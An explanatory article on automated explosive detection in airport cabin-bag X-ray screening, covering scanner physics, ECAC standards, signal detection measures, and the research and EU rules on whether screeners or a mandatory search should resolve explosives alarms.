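# Automated explosive detection in airport X-ray screening and screener decisions

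## How a cabin bag is screened and what an alarm means

Airports X-ray cabin bags to keep bombs, guns, knives and many other items off the aircraft. For decades, a single trained security officer, called a screener, looked at the X-ray image of each bag and decided whether to let it go or send it for a closer examination. Many scanners now also analyse the image and mark anything that might be explosive. These scanners are called explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB). Newer software, the automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS), does the same for guns and knives.

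When the detection software marks an X-ray image, an airport can leave the decision to the screener or send every marked bag to a search. It can also go further and let unmarked bags through without anyone looking at them. These arrangements differ in how many bombs they catch and how many harmless bags they delay, and researchers have tested some of these differences with professional screeners. Governments keep the exact detection thresholds secret, so the performance figures in public discussion come from published research.

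### One bag, from the belt to the search table

A passenger puts a rucksack containing a laptop, a washbag and a large piece of cheese on the belt. The scanner X-rays it, and the screener sees the image in false colour on a monitor. This first inspection is called primary screening. According to Bracceschi (2021), in *The challenges of X-ray image analysis and the value of training*, organic materials appear in shades of orange, metals in blue, and inorganic or mixed materials in green. Denser and thicker objects look darker. The laptop therefore appears as a patchwork of green and blue, and the cheese appears as an orange lump, as do many explosives.

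An EDSCB signals an alarm by drawing a coloured frame on the image around whatever the software has flagged, or, on the newest scanners, by placing a coloured patch over it. In this case the frame is around the cheese.

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports limit screeners to 15 seconds per image, and that European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after 20 minutes of continuous viewing. If the screener cannot clear the bag, or if local procedure does not let the screener decide, the rucksack goes to secondary screening. An officer wipes it and puts the wipe into a machine that looks for traces of explosive, and may then open the bag and search it by hand. In this example the suspect item is cheese, so the passenger gets the rucksack back a few minutes late.

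A bag may also go to further inspection because the X-rays cannot get through something inside it. Operators call this a dark alarm. According to Bracceschi, the usual advice is to scan the bag again from another angle or inspect it by hand.

A US National Academies committee that studied scanners for checked baggage reported an official estimate that each percentage point of false alarms costs the American government millions of dollars a year, mainly in staff time. With cabin bags, a false alarm also keeps the bag's owner waiting at the checkpoint.

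### How the scanner estimates density and atomic number

An X-ray beam weakens as it passes through a bag. If $I_0$ is the intensity that leaves the source and $I$ the intensity that reaches the detector, then

$$\ln\frac{I_0}{I} = \int \mu \, dl,$$

where $\mu$, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the material at each point along the path absorbs or scatters the beam. A single reading therefore gives a sum along a line. A thin piece of something dense and a thick piece of something light can produce the same number.

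A second energy helps because X-rays lose intensity in two main ways. Martz and Crawford (2009), in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies*, set out the method for American checked-bag scanners, and the physics is the same for a cabin bag. One process is photoelectric absorption, which rises steeply with the atomic number of the material. The other is Compton scattering, which depends mostly on how many electrons the material packs into a given volume, and so roughly on its density. At energy $E$ the two add up:

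$$\mu(E) \approx a_P\, f_P(E) + a_C\, f_C(E).$$

The functions $f_P$ and $f_C$ are known in advance, so the scanner only has to find the coefficients $a_P$ and $a_C$, which depend on the material. To solve for these two unknowns, it needs two readings along the same path with different X-ray spectra. It then uses the coefficients to calculate the material's density and "effective" atomic number, a kind of average for materials that contain several elements. Some scanners get the two spectra by varying the voltage on the X-ray tube. Others stack one detector on top of another, so that the upper one filters the X-rays that reach the lower one.

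The trouble with a flat image is that the line still runs through everything in its way. If the cheese lies behind the laptop, the estimate describes some blend of cheese and laptop. Older single-view machines are stuck with this. Multi-view machines add a second picture from the side, and, as CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) explains, this is the generation in which automated explosives detection came to cabin baggage. (CASRA is the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications, a Swiss body that studies and trains screeners.)

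In a computed tomography (CT) scanner, the X-ray source and detectors are mounted on a ring that circles the bag about twice a second. The scanner takes about a thousand readings a second, or about 500 angles per turn. A computer then uses a procedure called filtered back-projection to calculate a separate value for each small cube of the bag's volume, so each density estimate applies to a specific place in the bag rather than to a line through it. The screener can also rotate the resulting image and, on most systems, cut it into slices.

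Software divides the scanned volume into objects, measures the density, mass and (on dual-energy machines) atomic number of each, and compares the results with the values for known explosives. If an object's measurements fall within the range for an explosive and there is enough of the material, the scanner raises an alarm.

The machine detects materials whose estimated properties resemble those of explosives, not explosives themselves, as the National Academies committee bluntly stated. Martz and Crawford's chart shows that ordinary belongings such as food, cosmetics and plastics overlap with explosives in density. Measuring atomic number as well reduces the overlap but does not remove it. In a large, cluttered bag, the reconstruction contains artefacts that add measurement error. Manufacturers have to widen the acceptance range to allow for this error, so more harmless items fall inside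 it. The software can also merge two neighbouring objects and assign the combined object properties that neither has.

The same logic explains why an EDSCB does not detect knives. Steel is far outside the range for explosives, and a range wide enough to include it would set off an alarm for every key ring and umbrella. A knife differs from a hinge in its shape, and APIDS software learns such shapes from large collections of example images. *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), from the EU Global Threats programme, reports that the scarcity of these collections still slows progress. A checkpoint that has only explosives detection, however good, still needs a person to look at every cabin image.

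### The three standards

What the passenger has to unpack depends on the standard that the scanner has reached. The equipment list of ECAC (2026), the European Civil Aviation Conference, whose member states run a shared test programme, distinguishes three:

- **C1**: passengers take out both electronics and liquids (the category includes aerosols and gels).
- **C2**: laptops and other large electrical items may stay in the bag, but liquids come out.
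- **C3**: electronics and liquids may both stay in, though for most listed C3 equipment a 100 ml limit per container has applied since 2024.

Each entry in the list covers a configuration rather than a machine alone. A configuration consists of the hardware, a particular detection algorithm, particular trays and a document on how to use it, called the concept of operations (CONOPS). One CT scanner, the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX made by Smiths Detection, appears under all three standards in different configurations. National authorities also add their own conditions. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* approves C1 for use in airports and requires special approval for C2 and C3.

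Airports like the higher standards because passengers unpack less and the lanes move faster. But the image is more crowded, and the screener has to interpret a laptop and everything above and below it. C1 to C3 define what may stay in the bag but not who judges the alarm. Huegli and colleagues therefore separate the choice of leaving electronics in or taking them out from the choice of resolving alarms on screen or by a search.

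### Hits, false alarms and two kinds of trust

The experiment by Huegli and colleagues gives a convenient set of numbers. In each of its two conditions with automated detection, screeners saw 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb. Experts had placed the alarm frames by hand, to imitate a machine of known quality, and the alarms fell like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive in the image | 12 | 4 | 16 |
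| No explosive | 34 | 334 | 368 |
| Total | 46 | 338 | 384 |

The hit rate is the share of threat images that get an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless images that get one (here "harmless" means free of explosives, since 32 of the 368 contained a gun or a knife):

$$H = \frac{12}{16} = 0.75, \qquad F = \frac{34}{368} \approx 0.09.$$

Both rates can describe the machine alone, the screener alone, or the two working together. It helps to check which one an author means, because a machine with a 75% hit rate can be part of a system with a lower hit rate if screeners dismiss some of the machine's correct alarms.

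Neither rate means much without the other. A scanner that raised an alarm on every bag would have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, the standard treatment of this problem in psychology, separates the ability to tell threats from non-threats from the mere willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose that every bag yields a single score for how much it resembles a bag with explosives in it. The scores of harmless bags form one bell curve, the scores of threat bags form another of equal width further to the right, and a score above some cut-off triggers an alarm. Then

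$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves. The decision criterion, $c$, says where the cut-off lies relative to the point midway between them. A positive value means reluctance to raise an alarm and a negative value means readiness.

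For the machine in the table, $z(0.75) \approx 0.67$ and $z(0.09) \approx -1.34$, so $d' \approx 2.0$ and $c \approx 0.33$. Moving the cut-off to the midpoint, without improving the machine, raises the hit rate to about 84% and the false-alarm rate to about 16%.

For multi-view equipment of standard C2, Huegli and colleagues cite hit rates of 75 to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6 to 20%. If the lowest hit rate goes with the lowest false-alarm rate and the highest with the highest (a guess, though a natural one), then $d'$ is about 2.2 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Much of the variation in these figures could therefore come from different cut-offs rather than from differences in machine quality.

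Compliance is how often the screener answers "threat" when there is an alarm. A screener who answers "threat" to 23 of the table's 46 images with alarms has a compliance of 50%. Those 23 could include all 12 bombs and only 11 false alarms, which would be excellent work, or no bombs at all, which would be terrible. Careful studies therefore report compliance separately for correct and false alarms.

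Reliance is how often the screener answers "no threat" when there is no alarm. That answer is usually right, because 302 of the 338 images without an alarm contained nothing prohibited. But four contained a bomb, and a screener who answers "no threat" to three of those four has a reliance of 75% on images where reliance lets a bomb through. Psychologists call each of those three answers an omission error.

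An alarm can also mark a harmless area while a real threat lies elsewhere in the same image, for example by framing cheese when there is a knife in the side pocket. This is called a miscue. If the unmarked item is an explosive, a count by bags still records a hit because the bag set off an alarm. Whether it should count as a hit depends on how the bag is checked. An officer who empties the whole bag may well find the explosive, but a screener who looks only inside the frame, recognises cheese and clears the bag will miss it.

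### Threat image projection

Threat image projection (TIP) gives screeners practice at detecting bombs and lets their employers measure how well they do it, since real bombs almost never turn up at a checkpoint. During live screening, the software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then gives feedback. Huegli and colleagues estimate that TIP and covert tests, in which staff carry simulated threats through the checkpoint, together raise the share of images with a threat to about 2 to 4%.

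Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that EU rules require many airports to retrain screeners who fall below a minimum TIP hit rate, and that these screeners must pass a test before returning to work. They also asked 51 screeners to rate a random sample of 600 TIP images from one airport. The screeners judged 34% to have at least one flaw, either a visible artefact of the projection or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws mean that a TIP hit rate partly measures how well a screener spots the projection itself, though the researchers conclude that TIP still serves its purpose.

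### How often an alarm is right

The screener who sees a frame around the cheese does not need to know the hit rate. The hit rate starts from a bomb and gives the chance of an alarm. The screener starts from an alarm and wants the chance of a bomb, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). Bayes' rule gets from one to the other, and needs one more ingredient, the prevalence $p$, which is the share of bags that contain an explosive:

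$$\text{PPV} = \frac{H\,p}{H\,p + F\,(1-p)}.$$

In the experiment $p$ was 4.2%, so

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.042}{0.75 \times 0.042 + 0.09 \times 0.958} = \frac{0.0315}{0.1177} \approx 0.27.$$

The table gives nearly the same answer directly. Only 12 of the 46 alarms were correct, so nearly three in four were false. The machine was right about 346 of the 384 images, or 90%, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine that never raised an alarm would have been right about 368 of them, or 96%.

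Nobody publishes the true prevalence of explosives in cabin bags, but if it were one in a million, the same machine at an airport would raise about 90,000 false alarms per million bags and have a 75% chance of detecting the one bomb. About one alarm in 120,000 would then be correct (90,000 / 0.75). Bombs were some 42,000 times more common in the experiment, where false alarms already seemed numerous, than they would be at this airport.

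CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports that screeners' compliance depends on this probability, and recommends giving them clear instructions wherever fewer than half of all alarms are correct. That includes every working checkpoint. For half of this machine's alarms to be correct, more than one bag in ten would have to contain explosives. Alternatively, at a prevalence of one in a million, its false-alarm rate would have to fall below one harmless bag in a million. No working checkpoint is close to either condition.

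The alarm is still useful. It multiplies the odds of a bomb by $H/F$, or about 8, while the absence of an alarm divides them by $0.91/0.25$, or about 3.6. A bag that triggers an alarm at the imaginary airport is therefore about 30 times as likely to contain a bomb as one that doesn't, but it still almost certainly contains no bomb. People find it hard to act on both facts at once, especially when they hardly ever see a real threat. One common result is that people start to ignore correct alarms after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

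### Three ways to divide the decision

Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the alarmed image and decides whether the bag needs further search. Under an automated decision, every bag that sets off an explosives alarm goes to secondary screening, whatever the screener thinks of the image. Under alarm-only viewing, the screener sees only the alarmed images, and the other bags go through without the screener viewing them.

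CASRA notes that countries already differ over the first two arrangements. Something like the third has long been routine for checked baggage in the United States. In the system that Martz and Crawford describe, a suitcase that sets off no alarm goes straight to the aircraft, and officers at a display judge only those that do. Two of the three arrangements can therefore operate together. Alarm-only viewing is harder to apply to cabin bags, because passengers can reach them in flight and guns and knives matter too, so it has to rely on APIDS as well as explosives detection.

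Supporters of on-screen resolution and supporters of the automated decision disagree mainly about whether a screener can tell explosive from a harmless material such as cheese on a monitor. If so, looking first avoids many unnecessary searches, but otherwise it adds little except the risk that the screener will dismiss a correct alarm. CASRA reports that screeners sometimes had difficulty distinguishing bare explosive, without wires or a detonator, from harmless organic material. With a false-alarm rate of 9%, however, an automated decision means searching about one harmless bag in eleven, and people who run checkpoints disagree on whether that is tolerable.

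Under alarm-only viewing, screeners don't see the bags that set off no alarm. The machine in the example misses a quarter of the bombs, so the risk depends largely on how many of those a screener would catch by looking, and on how many guns and knives the software would let past. Advocates of alarm-only viewing reply that looking at every bag also has drawbacks. Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence* argues that people who have to inspect every image, including the obviously harmless ones, get bored.

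## The case for letting screeners judge each explosives alarm on screen

When the detection system puts a frame around a piece of cheese, the screener already has the image open to check the bag for guns and knives, and can often see what set off the alarm. Supporters of on-screen alarm resolution think it is wasteful to ignore the screener's judgement and send the bag to a search that will almost certainly confirm the item is cheese.

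Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, report that some countries still have screeners resolve alarms on screen because false alarms can slow the checkpoint. There is a precedent in US checked baggage screening, where officers already judge alarmed images on a display. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2008) reported that more than half of the two million people who flew each day used airports with automated systems of this kind.

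It is less clear whether the TSA takes the same view of cabin bags. When the TSA (2020) installed CT scanners at T.F. Green airport in Rhode Island, it announced that officers could turn the 3D image on screen and often clear items without opening the bag. It said that before CT, officers had opened items of concern and swabbed them for traces of explosive. Its security director for Detroit said the same about a scanner in Flint, Michigan, as did a director in Florida quoted in *TSA installs security screening at Tallahassee airport* (Security Magazine, 2022). None of them said whether the items cleared on screen included any that had set off an explosives alarm.

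A slide presentation by the TSA's manager for alarm resolution, *Alarm Resolution Capability Management* (Chan, 2019), comes closer. It listed the goal of resolving all alarms "through primary screening methods", and named CT as one of those methods. But it also listed the goal of reducing the number of decisions an officer has to make when resolving an alarm, which could just as well lead to more automation. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2023) still described alarm resolution as a subject of critical research. The TSA probably supports on-screen resolution at its CT checkpoints, but these statements are not enough to confirm it.

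### What it costs to search every alarmed bag

Published false-alarm rates range from 6 to 20%. Suppose, for illustration, that a lane screens 300 bags an hour and each search takes three minutes. At 6%, false alarms would lead to 18 unnecessary searches an hour, or 54 minutes of work. At 20%, they would lead to 60 searches, or 180 minutes of work, enough to occupy three officers full time.

Three hundred bags is a fast lane. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Initial Checkpoint CT Systems Fell Short of Requirements, IG Says*, a government inspector found that the TSA's first 300 checkpoint CT scanners averaged 170 items an hour, against a requirement of 200. The slower lane needs less searching per hour, though no less per bag:

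| Machine's false-alarm rate | Searching per hour at 300 bags | Searching per hour at 170 bags |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 54 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 9% | 81 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 20% | 180 minutes | 102 minutes |

Fifty-four minutes of work in an hour sounds like a job for one officer. In practice it would be a disaster, because alarms don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each search takes the same time $s$, queueing theory gives the average wait before a search begins as

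$$W = \frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho)}\, s,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the officer's time that searches take up. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $s = 3$ minutes, the average wait settles at 13.5 minutes. Now let the screener clear half of the false alarms on screen. The officer's workload falls by half, to $\rho = 0.45$, but the average wait falls to about 1.2 minutes, a reduction of more than 90%. For someone who runs a checkpoint, this is the best argument for on-screen resolution: near the limit of a search table's capacity, even a mediocre filter makes a very large difference to the queue.

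A real checkpoint is more complicated than this formula. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) gives the example of a single trace-detection machine that may slow the lane only if it draws staff away from hand searches and a backlog builds up. To account for such interactions, Sterchi and Schwaninger used discrete-event simulation in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput* (2016). In this method, a computer works through a sequence of events and updates the state of the checkpoint after each one. They took their inputs from an experiment with screeners and an analysis of the work at a checkpoint.

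Sterchi and Schwaninger's simulation, presented in 2015, tested 15 false-alarm rates for the scanner and a baseline without automated detection. It also compared three levels of screener experience and three durations for resolving an alarm by trace detection. CASRA reports 192 conditions, but the factors it lists multiply to only 144, so something else must have varied too. They simulated an hour of screening 200 times for each condition, or 38,400 hours in all, which would take about six years in a live trial at one checkpoint.

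The simulation only partly supports the case for on-screen resolution. Huegli and colleagues cite it as evidence that false-alarm rates in the published range can impair efficiency. But Sterchi and Schwaninger also derived recommendations for introducing automated detection that would raise security without reducing throughput, so false alarms need not slow a lane if the airport chooses the settings and staffing well. Huegli and colleagues also cite the simulation for the time that lanes save when electronics stay packed, and an airport could use some of that time for searches.

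There is also the question of what a search is worth. Suppose that screeners clear a share $q$ of the false alarms on screen and wrongly clear a share $m$ of the correct ones. If every search of a bag with a bomb would find it, the number of searches that on-screen resolution saves for each bomb it lets through is about

$$\frac{q\,F}{m\,H\,p}.$$

Take the machine from the earlier example ($H = 0.75$, $F = 0.09$) and let screeners clear half of the false alarms and one correct alarm in ten. If one bag in a million contains a bomb, each bomb that gets through buys a saving of 600,000 searches, or 30,000 hours of work. That is about 15 officers for a year, and most people would happily pay it to keep a bomb off an aircraft. If the true figure is one bag in a billion, the saving is 15,000 officers for a year, and the choice becomes much harder. (The calculation leaves out deterrence: bombs may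 be rare partly because attackers expect a search.)

The answer depends just as much on $m$. One in ten may be too optimistic, since Huegli and colleagues found that screeners ignored many alarms when electronics stayed in the bag. If screeners clear correct alarms as readily as false ones, they save labour only in the way a less sensitive machine would. Supporters of on-screen resolution therefore have to show that screeners' expertise helps them tell correct alarms from false ones.

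### Evidence that expertise helps

The most direct support comes from an experiment on guns and knives. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students who had never screened a bag. The screeners averaged about 16 months' experience, and none had more than three years. Participants had up to 20 seconds to decide whether a greyscale image contained a gun or a knife, and half of the 265 images did. To reject a bag, they first had to click on the suspicious item.

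Half of each group worked alone. The others had an automated aid, which they could switch between three levels whenever they liked: no support, a red frame around the whole bag, or a red frame around the suspected item. The aid was 75% reliable. It raised an alarm whenever there was a weapon, but it also produced false alarms and miscues. The researchers told participants only that the aid might sometimes fail.

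After excluding one student who performed very poorly, they had 15 people in each group:

| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Decision criterion ($c$) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Weapons correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |

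With the aid, the students were clearly better at telling weapons from harmless items, though still far behind the screeners. The screeners hardly improved. But the groups were so small that the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.26 in the screeners' $d'$. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).

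The screeners followed the aid more than the students did, the opposite of what Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected. The screeners' compliance of 76% was almost the same as the aid's reliability, and their reliance of 96% was close to the 100% that would have been ideal for an aid that never missed. (These two figures come from 12 of the 15 screeners, because the other three worked only with the aid switched off.) Students who reported more trust in the aid also complied with it more, but screeners showed no such relationship, as one would expect if they were judging the image rather than the aid's reputation.

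The researchers suggest that experts use an aid to confirm a judgement they have already formed, while novices use it as a guide. Supporters of on-screen resolution imagine screeners using aids this way. But the researchers did not ask participants how they had used the aid, and their evidence is a weak correlation between trust and experience that was not statistically significant.

The figures for $c$ also fit this account badly. With the aid, screeners became much readier to answer "threat". The average $d'$ and $c$ imply that their hit rate rose from roughly 76% to 84%, and their false-alarm rate from 6% to 9%. (In their discussion, the researchers describe a shift towards fewer "threat" answers, but the values they report imply more.) An aid that merely confirmed what screeners already thought would not have changed their answers this much. It seems to have made them more suspicious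 but no better at telling threats from harmless items.

Even so, the screeners did overrule many false alarms. If 75% reliability means that the aid was wrong on a quarter of all images, split evenly between false alarms on harmless bags and miscues, then a quarter of the harmless bags carried a false alarm. The screeners rejected only about 9% of harmless bags, so even if all of those bags had false alarms, they would have cleared nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. That would be more than enough to keep the search table moving in the queueing example above.

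### From guns and knives to explosives

A trained screener can recognise a gun by its shape, and can also recognise a hairbrush that the software has mistaken for a gun. An explosives alarm concerns material, and the screener has little independent evidence of what a lump is made of, because the orange colour inside the frame comes from the same scan that led the software to raise the alarm. The screener can add knowledge of shape and context, such as that people pack wedges of cheese, or that a lump has wires running into it.

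That knowledge is worth a good deal when the threat is a complete bomb. An improvised explosive device also has a power source, a trigger and a detonator, and Huegli and colleagues attribute well-trained screeners' success at finding such devices to these components. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, found that experienced screeners detected complete devices well without any automated help. The machine improved their detection only of bare explosive. Screeners with less than a year in the job benefited substantially with both. So the pattern from guns and knives, in which experts gain little from the aid and novices gain a lot, does carry over to complete bombs, but it breaks down for bare explosive, where even the experts needed the machine. (The same experiments favoured an automated decision over on-screen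 resolution.)

Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, concludes that a reliable machine raises detection when screeners' unaided performance is low. So where the machine helps most, it supplies information the screener lacks, and a screener who overrules it discards that information. Huegli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which screeners complied less with alarms when the targets were difficult. Supporters of on-screen resolution would instead want screeners to defer more to the machine when the image is hard to judge.

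Chavaillaz and colleagues note that guns and knives made the task fairly easy for the experts, who might have relied on the aid as novices do if they had been looking for explosives. Their set-up also differed from a checkpoint, mostly in ways that made the screeners' decisions look better. Half of the bags contained a weapon, so most alarms were on bags that had one, and it was sensible to agree with three alarms in four, which it would not be at a working checkpoint. The aid also never missed a weapon, so screeners could safely trust it when it gave no alarm, whereas real explosives detection misses some bombs. However, the images were in greyscale, without the colours that screeners normally use, so the screeners may have done worse than they would at work.

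Supporters can reply that the screener's tools have improved since then. CT lets the screener see the whole shape of the suspicious object, and airports can give screeners a set procedure for judging it. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) evaluated such a procedure for checked bags and concluded that it could raise screeners' $d'$ further with 3D images. Better views and a good procedure should help a screener recognise a hair dryer or spot a detonator, but they help much less with a plain block of organic material, because its shape reveals little about what it is made of.

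## The case for searching every bag that sets off an explosives alarm

A group of Swiss researchers around Adrian Schwaninger, the chairman of CASRA, has argued for years that every bag with an explosives alarm should go straight to secondary screening, rather than leaving the decision to the screener. If a screener can't tell a block of explosive from a block of cheese on the monitor, it is hard to see why the screener should have the last word on the alarm.

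The argument starts with correct alarms, where a screener's decision can't improve detection. A screener who agrees with the alarm sends the bag to be searched, which an automated decision would have done anyway, while one who disagrees lets a bomb that the machine had already detected onto the aircraft.

This is true, but it isn't enough to justify searching every bag that sets off an alarm. By the same logic, a screener can only improve the outcome for bags with false alarms, which are far more common. However, deciding each alarm by coin toss would also clear half of the false ones. The case for the automated decision needs evidence that screeners dismiss too many correct alarms for the number of false ones they clear.

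### The experiments at two airports

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler and colleagues directly compared on-screen alarm resolution with the automated decision. They ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The threats included complete bombs and bare explosive, and a third condition without automated detection served as a baseline.

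The automated decision had the best detection performance of the three. It also produced slightly more false alarms from screener and machine combined, which the researchers considered acceptable for a working checkpoint.

The finding that even experienced screeners needed the machine to detect bare explosive depends on whether screeners could overrule its alarms. *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (Sterchi, 2019), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, reports the two arrangements separately. When screeners could overrule the alarms, the machine improved detection of complete bombs only for inexperienced screeners. It improved detection of bare explosive only when screeners could not overrule it.

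So an airport that bought these scanners and kept on-screen resolution would have paid for better detection of bare explosive without getting it. This gap is serious because bare explosive is dangerous even without a detonator, since someone could add the missing parts after the checkpoint. It is also the strongest single finding for the automated decision, because bare explosive is the material screeners find hardest to judge by eye.

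There are a few reasons for caution. The screeners at the two airports differed in how used they were to automated aids as well as in years of service, so the larger benefit to newcomers may owe something to familiarity. "Acceptable" was the researchers' own judgement, and an airport with a queue out of the door might disagree. And Schwaninger is an author of nearly all the experiments on this question, so the case rests heavily on one group. (CASRA also develops training for screeners, though one would expect that to bias the group towards trusting screeners' judgement.)

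### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that the machine raises an alarm on 80% of bombs and 10% of harmless bags, and that screeners accept 60% of the correct alarms and 15% of the false ones. When there is no alarm, they flag 30% of the bombs and 5% of the harmless bags.

Write $H$ for the machine's hit rate, $a$ for the share of correct alarms that screeners accept, and $u$ for the share of bombs they flag without an alarm. If screeners treat the images without alarms in the same way under both arrangements, the combined hit rates are

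$$H_{\text{screen}} = aH + u(1-H), \qquad H_{\text{auto}} = H + u(1-H).$$

The false-alarm rates follow in the same way from the figures for harmless bags.

| Share sent to a search (illustrative) | On-screen resolution | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs with an alarm | 48% | 80% |
| Bombs without an alarm | 6% | 6% |
| **All bombs (hit rate)** | **54%** | **86%** |
| Harmless bags with an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
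| Harmless bags without an alarm | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| **All harmless bags (false-alarm rate)** | **6%** | **14.5%** |

On-screen resolution lets through 46 of every 100 bombs, compared with 14 for the automated decision, but it avoids well over half of the unnecessary searches.

The automated decision distinguishes explosives from harmless bags better than on-screen resolution does, even after allowing for the difference in false alarms. $d'$, which makes that allowance, is about 2.1 with the automated decision and 1.7 with on-screen resolution. If the screeners who resolve alarms on screen became more suspicious, until they too sent 14.5% of harmless bags to a search, their combined hit rate would rise from 54% to about 72%, compared with 86% for the automated decision. This estimate uses the equally wide bell curves that $d'$ assumes.

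Even 72% is probably too generous. Sterchi compared three measures of screeners' performance and found that $d'$ was not the best of them. The evidence consistently favoured

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr],$$

where $H$ and $F$ are now the hit and false-alarm rates of whatever one is measuring, and $s$ is the width of the bell curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for threats. Sterchi put $s$ at around 0.6, which means that threat images vary more than harmless ones in how suspicious they look. With that value, $d_a$ is about 1.3 for on-screen resolution and 2.1 for the automated decision, and the more suspicious screeners would reach a hit rate of only about 65%. The slope describes screeners, so it may differ for a screener combined with a machine, but the automated decision comes out ahead with either value.

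In the same example, screeners overrule the alarms on 32% of all bombs ($0.8 \times 0.4$) and 8.5% of all harmless bags ($0.1 \times 0.85$), so an overruled alarm still multiplies the odds of a bomb by 32/8.5, or about 3.8. Screeners flag 6% of the bombs and 4.5% of the harmless bags without an alarm, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Under on-screen resolution, officers therefore search the bags flagged without an alarm but clear the bags with overruled alarms, which are more likely to contain a bomb. A checkpoint can't stop searching bags flagged without an alarm, because screeners also flag bags for suspected guns and knives, which explosives detection does not find. But if it has time to search those bags for explosives, it is hard to justify skipping the overruled alarms.

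Screeners would dismiss more correct alarms as machines got better at detecting bombs. If the machine detected every bomb, the automated decision would send all of them to a search, while screeners who accepted 60% of correct alarms would send only 60%. Screeners might come to trust such a machine more, but bombs are so rare that nearly every alarm they saw would still be false.

The invented acceptance rates are close to measured ones. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners accepted 58% of correct alarms and 13% of false ones when electronics were out of the bag, and 46% and 8% when electronics stayed in. The same arithmetic, including their answers on images without alarms, gives on-screen resolution a combined hit rate of about 54% with electronics out and 39% with electronics in. Searching every bag that set off an alarm would have raised those rates to about 85% and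 80%. It would also have raised the false-alarm rate from about 9% to 18% with electronics out, and from about 4% to 13% with electronics in. In both conditions, the bags whose alarms screeners overruled were again more suspicious than the bags they flagged without an alarm.

No screener in that experiment worked under an automated decision, so the higher hit rates assume that screeners would behave the same way under one. They might instead stop looking for explosives because they know the machine decides about them. In the illustrative example, though, screeners alone find only 6 of the 86 detected bombs, so the automated decision would still have a hit rate of 80% even if screeners found none.

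Huegli and colleagues still recommend that screeners inspect every image carefully, partly because current machines miss certain bombs that only visual inspection can find. Under their proposal, screeners could no longer clear an explosives alarm but could still raise one.

### What European law requires

European law has moved most of the way towards this arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) rewrote point 4.1.2.6 of the EU's detailed aviation security rules, with effect from 1 April 2023. The new text treats explosives alarms differently from alarms on guns and knives:

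| Alarm | Equipment | How staff must resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Installed on or after 1 July 2023, or used with APIDS | Screen the bag again with an additional method |
| Explosives | Installed before 1 July 2023 and used without APIDS | To the screener's satisfaction, but with an additional method if the identity of an article is unclear |
| Guns, knives and other prohibited items | APIDS | To the screener's satisfaction |

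For a new scanner, this requirement in effect automates the decision. Even if the screener is certain that the frame contains cheese, someone has to examine the rucksack by another method. For cabin baggage, the permitted methods include a hand search, trace detection, and dogs combined with a hand search. The same requirement applies to a dark alarm, which a scanner raises when an item prevents it from detecting explosives. The usual advice for a dark alarm is to scan the bag again from another angle, but that doesn't appear to be enough on new equipment.

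The different treatment of guns and knives makes sense if screeners judge shapes better than materials, but the European Commission did not give this reason. The regulation's preamble refers only in general terms to changes in the threat and in technology, so there is little basis for saying that the Swiss experiments led to the rule.

The exception for older equipment covers only scanners without APIDS. An airport that installed a scanner in 2021 can let screeners resolve its explosives alarms on screen, but if the airport adds APIDS, screeners must use an additional method for every explosives alarm on that scanner. An upgrade bought to detect knives can therefore increase the number of bags an airport has to search for explosives.

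Even on exempt equipment, screeners can clear the cheese only if they recognise it as cheese, but they must send an orange lump that they can't identify for further screening. This compromise works only if screeners know when they are unsure. A screener who confidently mistakes explosive for cheese will see no reason to send the bag on. The Swiss experiments suggest that this happens often, because screeners who overrule a correct alarm have usually had the chance to call the bag suspicious and decided against it.

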